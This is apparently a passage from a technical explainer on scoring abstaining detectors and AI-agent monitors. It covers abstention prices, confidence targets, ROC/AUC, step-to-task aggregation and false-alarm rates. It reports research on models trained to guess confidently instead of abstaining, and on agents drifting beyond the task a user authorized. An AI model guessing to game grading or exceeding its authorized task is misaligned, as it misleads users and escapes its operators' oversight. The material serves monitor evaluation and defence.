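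The detector and the blank program break even when an abstention costs as much as the average decided case. The example detector's errors cost 1,270 over 890 decided cases, or about 1.43 per decided case, so any abstention price below 1.43 favours the blank program. A benchmark that gives a fixed credit for each abstention implicitly sets this price. For this detector, the credit is only useful if it corresponds to a price between 1.43 and 9.1. Below that range the blank program scores better, and above it the best policy is never to abstain. A better detector makes fewer costly errors, which lowers the bottom of the range, so a credit that works for strong detectors may still rank weak ones below the blank program.

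Designers who use a fixed credit should publish, alongside the detectors' results, the scores for abstaining on everything, flagging everything and clearing everything. They should also check whether the price of an abstention holds when many cases need review. A team that can review 110 cases for 2 each may not be able to review 1,000 at any price. Whatever its size, a fixed credit also rewards abstaining on an obvious attack as much as abstaining on a case that no one could settle.

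*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) cites a study in which reinforcement learning with abstention as an available action could produce a model that always abstains.

### Telling the test-taker the price

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose putting the price in the question. They are concerned with language models that answer factual questions, where abstaining means replying "I don't know", but the arithmetic is the same for detectors. Each question states a confidence target t and the scoring rule: 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining, and minus t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. If the model's answer has a probability q of being right, the expected score for giving it is

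q − (1 − q) · t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is positive only when q is greater than t, so answering is better than abstaining only above the target. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at a target of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75, and 9 points at 0.9. The paper mistakenly gives 2 for the penalty at 0.75. Some school exams have long worked this way, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT.

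Confidence targets are Chow's rule written as an exam instruction, with t equal to 1 − c. Their practical advantage is that abstaining on every question scores zero, so a negative total is worse than not answering at all.

A detector needs two confidence targets when misses and false alarms have different costs. With the example's costs, clearing a case is better than abstaining only if the detector is more than 98% confident that the case is benign, and flagging one is better only if it is more than 80% confident that the case is harmful. These targets set the penalties at 49 points for a miss and 4 for a false alarm. With 853 correct verdicts, 10 misses and 27 false alarms, the detector scores 853 − 490 − 108 = 255. If an abstention costs 1 instead of 2, the penalties rise to 99 and 9, and the score drops to −380.

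#### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues proposed the targets because ordinary grading encourages guessing. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, which amounts to a target of zero. Any answer with some chance of being right then has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used this kind of grading. They argue that developers who train and select models for high scores on such tests will get models that guess.

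Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give an example in the follow-up paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost everything and is wrong more than three quarters of the time. It still has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which makes far fewer errors because it often abstains.

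The claim about scores is arithmetic and hard to dispute, but whether the scores explain why models make things up is an empirical question about training. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) offer some support for that explanation in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, where they report that reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards often makes a model's confidence less reliable and leads it to give more wrong answers on other kinds of problems. Their remedy is to have the model state its confidence and to add to the reward a Brier score, which penalizes the squared gap between that confidence and the outcome.

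#### A benchmark that penalizes wrong answers

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Its index is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the number of questions and multiplied by 100. A wrong answer therefore loses as many points as a right one gains, which implies a confidence target of 50% for answering.

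At launch, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. The penalty for wrong answers changes the ranking, as its designers intended. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting shared the highest accuracy, 39%, but its published error rate implies that it got about 49% of the questions wrong, which gives an index of around −10.

The benchmark has the weakness of any fixed penalty for errors. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that abstained on every question would have come fourth. Every model they tested attempted at least 42% of the questions, but a developer could get a respectable rank by making a model always abstain. The implied accuracy target is also low for many uses. A model that answers every question and gets 51% right scores above one that never answers, and few people would want a medical chatbot that followed that standard. The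 instructions tell models that abstaining is better than being wrong and that they should answer only if they are confident, but Jackson and colleagues don't say whether the instructions state the penalty. If they don't, a model has to guess how confident it should be before answering.

#### Whether models respond to a stated target

Stating the target addresses the last of these problems only if models act on it. Moon tested 12 versions of small open language models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at a target of 0.75. With that line in place, raising the target from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by less than one percentage point, although a higher target should raise it. The target still made almost no difference when Moon told the models the probability that a proposed answer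 was correct, so that they only had to compare that probability with the target.

Larger models do better on this point. Kalai and colleagues tested four leading 2025 models, which abstained more as the target rose. However, all four had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have scored higher by never answering. According to Moon's summary, *I-CALM* (2026) found that selective answering depended far more on the reward for abstaining than on the penalty for errors. In theory the two are interchangeable, since a penalty of 3 for errors creates the same incentive as a credit of 0.75 for abstaining.

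A high abstention rate under a stated target therefore isn't evidence that a model is following the target. Developers of monitors that are prompted language models should check that abstentions change when the stated penalties do. A monitor that outputs a score avoids this problem because the operator applies the thresholds outside the model.

Kalai and colleagues concede in their 2025 paper that their scoring treats all wrong answers as equally bad, and that penalties matched to real harm would be impractical because harm depends on the application and the user. They argue that "somewhat arbitrary" targets are acceptable because a stated rule at least allows objective grading. That is reasonable for a general benchmark, but an operator choosing a monitor for a particular job still needs penalties that fit that job.

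### Calibration and the share of harmful cases

The three-way rule works only if p is a calibrated probability, meaning, for example, that about 2% of the cases to which the detector assigns a 2% chance of harm are harmful. Calibration errors near the lower threshold are especially damaging when misses have a high cost. If a detector assigns 1% to a group of cases of which 5% are harmful, it will clear them at an expected cost of 5 each, when abstaining would have cost 2 each.

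Such small probabilities are also hard to check. If a tester examines 150 cleared cases and finds none harmful, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that the harmful share is below about 2%.

Calibration on one set of cases may not carry over to another. Moon asked each model whether its own answer was correct, used questions from one quiz dataset to convert the response into a probability, and applied the target outside the model. On a second quiz dataset, at a target of 0.75, this method scored worse than simply including the line that offered "I abstain" as a reply.

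The result also depends on the share of harmful cases. Suppose only 1% of cases in service are harmful, instead of the 10% in the test, and the detector flags, clears and abstains at the same rates within each class. Just under 2% of the cases it abstains on are then harmful. Per 1,000 cases, the total cost is 599 if a reviewer resolves the abstentions and 597 if the system clears them, so reviews that saved a lot of money in the test no longer save any. Anyone who reports a total cost should also state the share of harmful cases it assumes.

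### When people disagree about the costs

Prices are often the weakest part of the calculation. Franc and colleagues note that errors and rejections may be measured in different units. For example, a hospital can put a price on an extra scan, but a missed tumour harms the patient's health.

An operator can set a limit instead of a price. They can fix the highest acceptable error rate among decided cases and decide as many cases as possible, or fix the share of cases to decide and minimize the errors. Franc and colleagues prove that both approaches lead to the same kind of rule as a price does, with a cutoff on the expected cost of the best verdict. *MOBA* (2019) describes a third option, from Pietraszek, that caps the share of abstentions and needs only the costs of the two errors. According to *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019), a cap suits situations where nobody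 can price an abstention precisely and the bottleneck is how fast someone can process the withheld cases. All of these options still involve a judgment about costs, since a team that hires reviewers for 110 cases in every thousand is implicitly deciding what the 111th review is worth.

The alternative is to report results over a range of prices. For the running example, with a miss at 100 and a false alarm at 10:

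| Price of an abstention | Detector as it stands | Flag the 110 abstentions | Clear the 110 abstentions | Abstain on all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,380 | 2,170 | 3,270 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1,490 | 2,170 | 3,270 | 2,000 |
| 5 | 1,820 | 2,170 | 3,270 | 5,000 |
| 10 | 2,370 | 2,170 | 3,270 | 10,000 |

Of these four policies, the current detector has the lowest cost when a review costs between 1.43 and 8.2. People who disagree about whether a review costs 2 or 5 can therefore agree to keep the current detector.

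Friedel extends this to all three costs at once. Dividing every cost by the cost of a miss leaves two ratios, f/m and a/m, and she plots a detector's expected cost as a surface above them, so that readers can look up their own prices. (On an ROC curve, f/m and the share of harmful cases together determine the slope at the best single threshold.)

A range of prices can also settle comparisons that the bounds on error rates leave open, such as the earlier one with a binary detector whose rates were 80% and 5%. If a miss costs 100 and a false alarm costs 10, the binary detector costs 2,450. The example detector costs less whatever the price of abstention, because flagging all its abstentions would cost only 2,170.

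If a miss costs 40, the binary detector's total cost is 1,250 and the example detector's is 670 plus 110 times the cost of an abstention. The example detector is then cheaper only if an abstention costs less than about 5.3. If an abstention costs 6, the binary detector is the better choice when a miss costs 40, but the detector that abstains is better when a miss costs 100.

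## ROC and AUC when abstention comes from one score

Comparing detectors by a weighted total of their errors and abstentions requires someone to choose the weights. An ROC curve doesn't need weights, because it shows the true and false positive rates at every threshold. But those rates are its only two axes, and it isn't obvious where abstentions belong on it. That depends on how the detector abstains. If it computes a single harm score and abstains when the score falls in a middle range, the curve and the area under it (AUC) keep their usual meaning. In most other arrangements they don't, although software will usually still report an AUC.

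### Two thresholds, two points

Suppose the detector in the running example applies an upper and a lower threshold to a single score. *An Optimal Reject Rule for Binary Classifiers* (Tortorella, 2000) describes such a detector by two points on the score's ROC curve, one for each threshold.

A binary detector that used only the upper threshold would flag 70 of the 100 harmful cases and 27 of the 900 benign ones, which is the point (0.03, 0.70). One that used only the lower threshold would flag everything the example detector either flags or abstains on. That makes 90 harmful cases and 117 benign ones, or the point (0.13, 0.90). The abstained cases lie between the two points, so subtraction gives their shares:

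- Benign cases withheld: 0.13 − 0.03 = 10%
- Harmful cases withheld: 0.90 − 0.70 = 20%

These points are the same two pairs of rates that came from counting every abstention first as a clearance and then as a flag. The likelihood ratios calculated earlier are the slopes of the lines connecting the points and the corners of the plot. The slope is 23.3 from the origin to the first point (a flag), 2.0 between the two points (an abstention), and 0.11 from the second point to the top right corner (a clearance).

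Pietraszek (2005), in *Optimizing Abstaining Classifiers using ROC Analysis*, builds the same detector from two binary classifiers, a strict one that flags fewer cases and a lenient one that flags more. The detector flags a case if both classifiers flag it, clears it if both clear it, and abstains if they disagree. The construction requires the lenient classifier to flag everything the strict one flags. Two thresholds on one score always satisfy this condition, but other kinds of classifiers, such as sets of learned rules, generally violate it. Pietraszek observed that they typically do so on only a small fraction of cases and that the method still worked well, but left a proper study for later.

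### Choosing the two points

Because the points are on a curve, an operator who knows the costs can find the best pair from the slope of the curve. Let m be the cost of a miss and f the cost of a false alarm, as before. Pietraszek lets an abstention cost a different amount for each true class, so let a_H be its cost on a harmful case and a_B its cost on a benign one. With H harmful and B benign cases, the best thresholds are where the curve has these slopes:

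slope at the upper threshold = (f − a_B) / a_H · B/H

slope at the lower threshold = a_B / (m − a_H) · B/H

The first condition comes from lowering the upper threshold slightly, which turns a few abstentions into flags. This reduces the loss by a_H for each harmful case among them and increases it by f − a_B for each benign one. The threshold is optimal when the total reduction equals the total increase. The second condition follows in the same way from the choice between abstaining and clearing.

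Abstaining is worthwhile only if a_H/m + a_B/f is at most 1, where each term is the penalty for abstaining as a fraction of the penalty for the error it avoids. If the sum is greater than 1, the best detector has a single threshold. When a_H and a_B are equal, this condition is the same as the limit on the abstention penalty derived earlier.

At the earlier costs (100 for a miss, 10 for a false alarm, 2 for any abstention), the two slopes are 36 and 0.18. No part of the example's three-line curve is as steep as 36, so the detector should flag nothing and abstain on the 97 cases it now flags, as the cost totals also showed. If an attack keeps doing damage while it waits for a reviewer, so that abstaining on a harmful case costs 20, the slopes become 3.6 and 0.23, and the current thresholds are the right ones. Assigning the same cost to every abstention may therefore make a detector abstain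 too often.

Tortorella's and Pietraszek's methods use only the order of the scores, so the scores don't have to be calibrated probabilities. The methods do need labelled cases to draw the curve, and an inaccurate curve gives poor thresholds. Tortorella tested his method on medical records of 768 women, 268 of whom had diabetes, using about 150 of the records to draw the curve and check the result. Abstaining was worthwhile under three of the seven sets of costs he tried, and it reduced the total cost in all three. With the highest error costs, the abstention rates expected from the curve were 69% for diabetic patients and 56% for healthy ones, and the rates on the test records were 70% and 57%. With the lowest error costs of the three, the classifier abstained on 18% of the healthy patients, compared with the 14% expected from the curve.

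Pietraszek offers three ways to define the best pair of points:

- The cost-based model charges for abstentions and minimizes the total cost, as above.
- The bounded-abstention model caps the share of cases withheld and minimizes the cost of errors per decided case. If 1,000 cases arrive in an hour and the reviewers can handle 50, the cap is 5%.
- The bounded-improvement model sets a maximum cost per decided case and withholds as few cases as possible. In the example, the best single threshold costs 2.17 per case, and the detector that abstains costs 1.43 per decided case, so it would satisfy a demand for a 30% reduction.

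Only the first model's solution can be read off the slopes. The other two require a numerical search, and the best point may fall between two thresholds in the data.

Pietraszek tested all three models on 15 public datasets, comparing each abstaining classifier with a binary classifier that used the best single threshold. The cost-based model had a significantly lower cost in 152 of 180 runs, and the bounded-abstention model in 179 of 180. The 152 wins are better evidence because those runs assigned a cost to every abstention. The bounded-abstention model's cost is averaged over only the cases it decides, so it can beat the binary classifier, which must decide every case, just by abstaining on hard ones.

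### What AUC still measures

AUC is valid for this kind of detector because the detector scores every case, including those on which it abstains, before it applies the thresholds. Moving the thresholds changes the outputs but not the order of the cases by score, and AUC depends only on that order. An evaluator should therefore calculate AUC from the raw scores of all 1,000 cases.

The six counts limit the AUC to a range but don't determine it, since they don't record how the score orders the cases within each output. In 85.3% of pairs of one harmful and one benign case, the harmful case has the higher output (counting an abstention as higher than a clearance and lower than a flag), and in 12.8% both cases have the same output. The AUC is therefore between 0.853 and 0.981.

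Two detectors could produce exactly the same outputs on all 1,000 cases even if their scores had AUCs of 0.86 and 0.98. The score with the higher AUC would help if the operator later moved the thresholds, or if reviewers worked through the abstentions from the highest score down. It would make no difference at the current thresholds if every abstention were treated alike.

AUC also doesn't reflect where the thresholds are or how often the detector abstains. It would stay the same if the operator moved the thresholds together until the detector decided every case, or apart until it abstained on 900. A report on such a detector should give the two ROC points next to the AUC. Readers can reconstruct all six counts from (0.03, 0.70), (0.13, 0.90) and the numbers of harmful and benign cases.

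### When the abstentions come from somewhere else

Hendrickx and colleagues classify detectors by how the part that abstains is connected to the part that predicts. In their terms, the two-threshold detector has a dependent rejector, which decides from the predictor's own output. A separated rejector is an independent model, typically one that filters out unfamiliar cases. For example, in *Effect of reject option on classifier performance*, Dreiseitl and Osl (2011) took probabilities from a logistic regression and used a separate one-class support vector machine to find outliers.

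When a separate filter decides which cases to abstain on, those cases can have any score. Suppose the example detector abstains on code in unfamiliar programming languages, and that 15 of the 20 harmful cases and 10 of the 90 benign cases it withholds have scores above the flagging threshold. Without the filter, the detector would flag 85 harmful cases and 37 benign ones at that threshold, which gives the point (0.041, 0.85) on the score's ROC curve. The point (0.03, 0.70) is not on that curve, because it describes the score and the filter together. Someone who drew a curve through it would underrate the score.

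When a filter withholds some cases, AUC over all the scores is still a fair measure of the predictor, provided the predictor scored the withheld cases. It does not measure how the detector performs in use, because the filter overrides the predictor's ranking. If the filter stops cases before the predictor scores them, AUC cannot be computed for the full set.

Anyone with the scores can check whether a detector's abstentions come from a single score by sorting the cases by score. If so, the abstentions form one unbroken block, with the flagged cases above it and the cleared cases below.

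### Abstentions recorded as numbers

Evaluation software often expects one number per case, so a programmer has to choose what to enter for an abstention. Common choices are 0, on the grounds that the detector raised no alarm, and 0.5, on the grounds that it was undecided. Neither is neutral. If the example detector outputs only its three labels, with a flag recorded as 1 and a clearance as 0, the AUC depends on the number chosen for the third:

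| Abstention recorded as | AUC |
|---|---|
| 0, the same as a clearance | 0.835 |
| 1, the same as a flag | 0.885 |
| 0.5 | 0.917 |
| Nothing (case dropped) | 0.921 |

A binary detector with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 5% has an AUC of 0.875 by the same method. It does better than the example detector in the first row and worse in the other three.

Recording abstentions as 0 lowers the AUC more when the decided cases keep their graded scores. The 20 withheld harmful cases then rank below every cleared case, including the 783 benign ones they previously outranked. The AUC drops by about 0.16, from roughly 0.92 to 0.75, although the detector hasn't changed.

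Recording an abstention as 0.5 is harmless only if 0.5 falls between the two thresholds. If the detector flags everything above 0.3, an abstention recorded as 0.5 outranks a flagged case that scored 0.4. For a detector that outputs only labels, ranking abstentions in the middle is reasonable if their likelihood ratio is between those of flags and clearances, as it is here. If a detector abstained mainly on strange but harmless inputs, abstentions could have a lower ratio than clearances, and the middle would be the wrong place for them. The safest practice is to store the raw score and the output in separate fields, and to leave the score empty if there was none.

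Labels also give fewer points on the ROC curve than scores do. A binary classifier tested on one dataset produces one point, as Pietraszek notes, and a detector with three ordered labels produces two. Software joins these points to the corners with straight lines, and a system could reach any point on the lines by choosing at random between neighbouring thresholds. However, the ROC curve from scores usually bulges above these lines, so a detector tends to have a lower AUC when it reports only labels than when it reports scores. A gap between AUCs of 0.875 and 0.92 may exist only because one developer exported labels and the other exported scores.

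### AUC on decided cases only

Dropping the abstentions from the example gives the detector a false-positive rate of 3.3% and a detection rate of 87.5%. On the full set of cases, the straight line between the detector's two ROC points has a detection rate of only about 71% at the same false-positive rate. No case's score or output changed, so the apparent gain of 17 percentage points comes entirely from removing 20 harmful cases that the detector did not catch.

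The four-case example from the first section shows the same thing for AUC. The two harmful cases scored 0.9 and 0.4, the two benign ones scored 0.5 and 0.1, and the AUC was 0.75. If the detector abstains on scores from 0.4 to 0.5, only the harmful case at 0.9 and the benign case at 0.1 remain, and the AUC rises to 1, even though the detector still ranks the two cases it abstains on in the wrong order.

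Some of this improvement is guaranteed when a detector withholds the same share r of both classes. Removing those cases divides both coordinates of every point above the flagging threshold by 1 − r, which moves the point outward along a straight line from the origin. Since an ROC curve normally flattens as it rises, the new point is on or above the old curve. The same argument applies at the other end of the curve. Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2018) rely on this result in *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown*, and on real data they try to keep the two shares close.

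AUC on the decided cases can also fall when a classifier abstains on a larger share of one class than the other. Guan and colleagues ran Pietraszek's bounded-abstention method, with equal costs for both errors, on an abalone dataset with 8% positive cases. As they raised the cap on abstentions from 10% to 30%, the AUC on the decided cases fell from 0.847 to 0.784. At the 30% cap, the classifier abstained on 73% of the positive cases and 27% of the negative ones. A monitor that abstained on attacks at that rate would stay within its review budget but give no verdict on most of them. Guan and colleagues' own method sets a separate cap for each class. With both caps at 30%, it reached an AUC of 0.893 and abstained on 28% of the positive cases.

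#### Abstaining in order to raise AUC

In *AUC-based Selective Classification*, Pugnana and Ruggieri (2022) deliberately use AUC on decided cases. One of their main examples is credit scoring, where a lender cares how well the model ranks applicants. They look for the band of scores where the model should abstain to maximize AUC on the remaining cases, while still deciding at least a set share of all cases.

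Pugnana and Ruggieri's method uses the fact that AUC is an average. Each positive case scores higher than some share of the negative cases, and the AUC is the mean of these shares. Removing a positive case whose share is below the mean therefore raises the AUC. Removing a negative case raises it if the share of positives that score above that case is below the mean. The cases to remove are therefore low-scoring positives and high-scoring negatives. Because a case's true class is unknown when a real system decides whether to abstain, Pugnana and Ruggieri derive a band of scores in which removing a case of either class raises the AUC. Their algorithm, AUCROSS, estimates the band from the training data and then widens or narrows it to match the required coverage.

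The AUCROSS paper compares the method with several others that abstain to improve accuracy. On the GiveMe dataset, in which 6.7% of cases are positive, the standard accuracy-based rule's AUC fell from 0.861 when it decided 99% of cases to 0.738 when it decided about 75%. Over the same range, AUCROSS's AUC rose from 0.868 to 0.904. The accuracy-based rule probably did worse because it withholds cases with a predicted probability near one half. When positives are rare, few cases score that high, and those that do include many of the positives that the model ranks best. On a more balanced dataset, with 25% positives, both methods' AUCs improved as they withheld more cases. However, using AUCROSS lowers accuracy on the decided cases.

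This use of AUC is sound if the operator needs a ranking of the accepted cases, for instance when a lender ranks the applicants its model will score and sends the rest to a loan officer. Comparing detectors this way requires that they decide the same share of cases and that the share withheld from each class be reported too. Pugnana and Ruggieri also define AUC without the half credit for ties. This hardly matters for graded scores, but for the example detector's labels it would lower the AUC on decided cases from 0.921 to 0.846.

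### A third axis

Some researchers have tried to include abstention in the ROC plot by adding a dimension. Hendrickx and colleagues credit Ferri and Hernández-Orallo (2004) with a plot whose third axis is the share of cases on which the classifier abstains, which turns the curve into a surface. *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection* (2015) describes a different version for classifiers that must also reject outliers. It uses separate false-positive rates for outliers from known classes and outliers from unknown classes, and takes the volume under the surface as the overall score.

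For a detector with a single score, a third axis for abstentions adds no information to the ROC curve. Each pair of thresholds corresponds to two points on the ordinary curve, and anyone who knows the share of harmful cases can calculate the abstention rate from those points. The surface that the third axis creates is more informative when a separate filter does the abstaining, because the operator can then change the filter's cutoff and the flagging threshold independently. But drawing the surface takes many more test results, and *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection* notes that a classifier trained to abstain may need retraining for every new abstention rate. The volume under the surface has the same weakness as AUC, since it averages over settings that nobody would use.

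### Estimating the withheld verdicts

An evaluator who has the scores can apply a single threshold to all cases and count how many the detector would have got right without abstaining. The example detector would get 943 of the 1,000 cases right at the upper threshold and 873 at the lower one.

An outside tester may receive only the verdicts that the detector releases. *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas, 2023) gives the example of a company that offers a free image classifier, which abstains on some inputs, and a paid version that never abstains. A customer who can test only the free version wants to know how good the paid one is. The customer needs what Choe and colleagues call the counterfactual score, which is the expected score of the classifier's predictions if it could not abstain.

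The example detector is right on 853 of its 890 decided cases, an accuracy of 95.8%. With accuracy as the score, its counterfactual score is (853 + c)/1,000, where c is the number of the 110 withheld verdicts that would have been right. The score is therefore between 85.3% and 96.3%, which is the earlier range of error rates subtracted from 100%. Narrowing the range requires an estimate of c, which Choe and colleagues treat as a missing-data problem that needs two assumptions.

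The first is that scores are missing at random. Among cases with the same input, whether the detector abstained must be independent of whether its verdict would have been right. This assumption is weaker than the one Ma and colleagues made about unreadable heart scans, because it allows the detector to abstain more often on difficult inputs. It holds whenever the test data are independent of the training data, because the detector then has no information about the true label beyond what is in the input. It can fail if the test cases were in the training set.

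The second assumption, positivity, is more demanding. For every input, the detector must have at least some fixed positive chance ε of giving a verdict. The tester can then learn about the withheld cases from similar ones that the detector happened to decide.

A detector with two fixed thresholds violates this assumption because it abstains on every case that scores in the band between them, so the tester never sees a verdict on such a case. The decided cases all score outside the band and don't show how accurate the detector would be inside it. The released verdicts would be the same whether the detector was right on all 110 withheld cases or wrong on all of them, so no statistical method can recover c from those data alone.

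Choe and colleagues suggest that auditors require vendors to supply a version that gives verdicts on a small random share of the cases where it would normally withhold them. Suppose the example detector released 10% of its withheld verdicts, or 11 cases, and 8 were right. The best estimate of c would be 80, for a counterfactual score of 93.3%. With so few cases, a 95% confidence interval for the score would run from about 90% to 96%, a little over half the width of the range before the test. A more precise estimate would need a larger ε or many more cases.

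#### The estimator and its tests

When the chance of abstaining varies from case to case, the tester has to estimate it. Choe and colleagues use a standard tool from causal inference, the doubly robust estimator:

estimate = average of [ μ(x) + (1 − R)/(1 − π(x)) · (S − μ(x)) ]

Here μ(x) is the predicted score on input x, learned from the decided cases, and π(x) is the estimated chance of abstaining on it. R is 1 if the detector abstained and 0 otherwise, and S is the actual score of a released verdict. The estimator predicts a score for every case, then corrects the predictions using their errors on decided cases, with extra weight on the kinds of case the detector rarely decides. The estimates of μ and π can be fairly rough because only the product of their errors has to be small.

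In a simulation with 2,000 cases, Choe and colleagues compared two classifiers that abstained mostly near their decision boundaries. Their accuracies were 86% and 81% on the cases they decided, but would have been 86% and 74% without abstentions, so the gap on decided cases was 5 points instead of 12. Over 1,000 repetitions, the 95% confidence intervals for the difference in accuracy without abstentions missed the true value 5% of the time, as expected, when flexible models estimated μ and π. With linear models, the intervals missed it every time because neither function was close to linear.

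They also tried the method on image classifiers with fixed thresholds, which break the positivity assumption. Two versions of the same classifier abstained below confidence levels of 80% and 50%. The interval for the difference between their counterfactual scores correctly included the true value, zero. Choe and colleagues attribute this to luck, since the two versions abstained on similar images and had similar hidden scores on them.

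A high counterfactual score also doesn't show that a detector abstains well. If all 110 withheld verdicts in the example would have been wrong, the detector chose its abstentions perfectly, yet its counterfactual score is 85.3%, the lowest possible. Condessa and colleagues proposed a measure that instead credits abstentions that avoided an error, adding them to the correct verdicts. It would give this detector 96.3%. The counterfactual score is the right measure when someone may rely on the hidden verdicts later, for example if the reviewers are unavailable and the system has to act on the detector's best guess.

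## ROC and AUC for monitors that combine many scores

So far, each case has had at most one score, but a monitor for an AI agent usually has many. It may score every step of a task, and the operator may run several detectors on each step or let the agent try the same task more than once. The monitor must combine these scores into one alarm so that the operator can decide whether to stop the task. Its AUC depends on how it combines them and on whether each step or each task counts as a case.

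### From many scores to one alarm

An aggregate score is one number made from several scores for the same case, such as their maximum or mean. The unit is whatever the operator pays for when an alarm goes off, which may be a message, an action or a whole task. Suppose a monitor scores each step of two five-step tasks:

| Step scores | Maximum | Mean | Third-highest | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.9, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
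| 0.6, 0.4, 0.6, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The maximum ranks the first task as more suspicious, but the other three rules rank the second higher. The maximum suits harm that happens in a single step, such as deleting a database, while the mean suits harm that builds up gradually.

Several common alarm rules are thresholds on one of these columns. Raising an alarm if any step scores above t is the same as checking whether the maximum score is above t. Requiring at least k of n steps to score above t is the same as requiring the kth-highest score to be above t, so a majority rule over five steps uses the third-highest score. Varying t gives each rule an ordinary ROC curve.

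If each voter instead applies its own fixed threshold and passes on only a verdict, the combined score is the share of voters that flag the case. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, describe this share as the score that ensembles such as random forests use. Five voters can produce only six different shares, so the ROC curve has at most five points between its endpoints.

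Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested how much the rule matters. They wanted to detect agents that fail a task but still give a fluent answer. Their monitor scores each step by how far the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally on the way to an output) are from those in successful runs. Combining the same step scores in four ways gave these AUCs:

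| Test set | Maximum | Mean | Mean of three highest | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer-service agent, Llama 8B | 0.810 | 0.651 | 0.725 | 0.596 |
| Arithmetic, Qwen 32B | 0.809 | 0.840 | 0.853 | 0.656 |
| Arithmetic, Mistral 24B | 0.631 | 0.657 | 0.655 | 0.669 |

The customer-service agents mostly failed at a single step, where they gave up, and taking the maximum score picks out that step. A wrong arithmetic answer slightly affected several steps, so averaging a few high scores worked better.

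In the last row, a monitor that compares the text of each run with the text of successful runs had an AUC of 0.669. The activation monitor had a lower AUC with the maximum and tied with the last step, so how the two monitors compare depends on the rule. Naagarajan and Streif had chosen the maximum in advance and kept it, although it was best or tied for best on only 3 of 13 datasets.

### When the AUC of an aggregate is meaningful

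The AUC of an aggregate score keeps its usual meaning, with units in place of cases, and applies to the alarms the system actually raises, under four conditions:

- The evaluator chooses the rule before seeing the test results. Someone who tries four rules and reports the best AUC has given the monitor four chances to look good by luck.
- Each unit has one score and one label, at the same level. Suppose harmful tasks have one harmful step in ten, but every step inherits the label of its task. A perfect step detector would then have an AUC of only 0.55, because it rightly gives low scores to the nine harmless steps.
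- No unit drops out. A task with some scores missing still needs an aggregate score. Leaving out such tasks distorts the AUC in the same way as computing it on decided cases only.
- The alarm is a threshold on the aggregate. If an operator stops a task when any step scores above 0.9 or when the mean is above 0.6, the system's operating point need not be on the ROC curve of either the maximum or the mean.

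*Beyond Suspicious Steps* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2026) shows how much results for individual steps and whole tasks can differ. It studies agents that use only legitimate tools but drift away from the task the user authorized. Nine measures of individual steps, each computed with three models, reached an AUC of at most 73.5%. When a language model scored whole trajectories for departures from the agent's role, goal and evidence, the AUC was between 97% and 99%. The two approaches differ in both the scoring method and the unit scored, so the comparison can't show how much each contributes to the gap.

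An AUC that meets all four conditions can still measure something trivial. A long task has more chances to produce one high score, so the maximum score partly measures length. In the main test by Naagarajan and Streif, the number of steps alone had an AUC of 0.716. Their monitor had an AUC of 0.787, which fell to 0.679 after they removed the part of the score that transcript length could predict.

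### False alarms per step and per task

Operators often pay for false alarms per task, but developers may measure them per step. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the relation for a monitor that raises an alarm if any step does. If each of n benign steps has a false-alarm rate of p, and the steps are independent, the rate for the whole task is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A false-alarm rate of 5% per step therefore becomes 40.1% over ten steps. The table below also includes the running example's detector, treating its 1,000 cases as steps. The detector flags 3% of benign cases and abstains on another 10%.

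| Steps in a benign task | Any false alarm, at 5% per step | Example detector: any false alarm | Example detector: any false alarm or abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 3.0% | 13.0% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 14.1% | 50.2% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 26.3% | 75.2% |
| 20 | 64.2% | 45.6% | 93.8% |

The last column matters if an abstention also interrupts the task. If the monitor abstains on 10% of benign steps, only a quarter of benign ten-step tasks would finish without a flag or an abstention.

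Detection rates rise too, partly because a false alarm on a harmless step counts as detecting a harmful task. Suppose a harmful ten-step task has one harmful step, which the example detector flags 70% of the time. The chance of at least one flag in the task is 77%, because the detector may also flag one of the nine harmless steps. The extra seven percentage points come from cases where the detector misses the harmful step and flags only harmless ones.

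Steps in the same task are rarely independent. Without that assumption, Gao notes, the false alarm rate per task can be anywhere from p to np, capped at 100%. For example, if a monitor flags 50 of the 1,000 steps in 100 benign ten-step tasks, the rate per task is 5% when all the flags fall in five tasks and 50% when each falls in a different task.

A row-level AUC treats each step as a separate row of data, so it is the same in both situations. It compares the pool of harmful steps with the pool of benign ones, and moving a score from one benign task to another changes neither pool. Collecting more steps makes the row-level AUC more precise, but the evaluator has to group the steps by task to tell the two situations apart.

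Readers of row-level results can also end up looking at the wrong part of the ROC curve. If steps are independent, keeping false alarms at 5% per ten-step task requires a false alarm rate of about 0.5% per step. A high detection rate at 5% false alarms per step is a poor guide to the detection rate at 0.5%.

### Voters that abstain

Suppose five detectors vote on a case. Two flag it, one clears it and two abstain. The share of flags depends on how the abstentions count:

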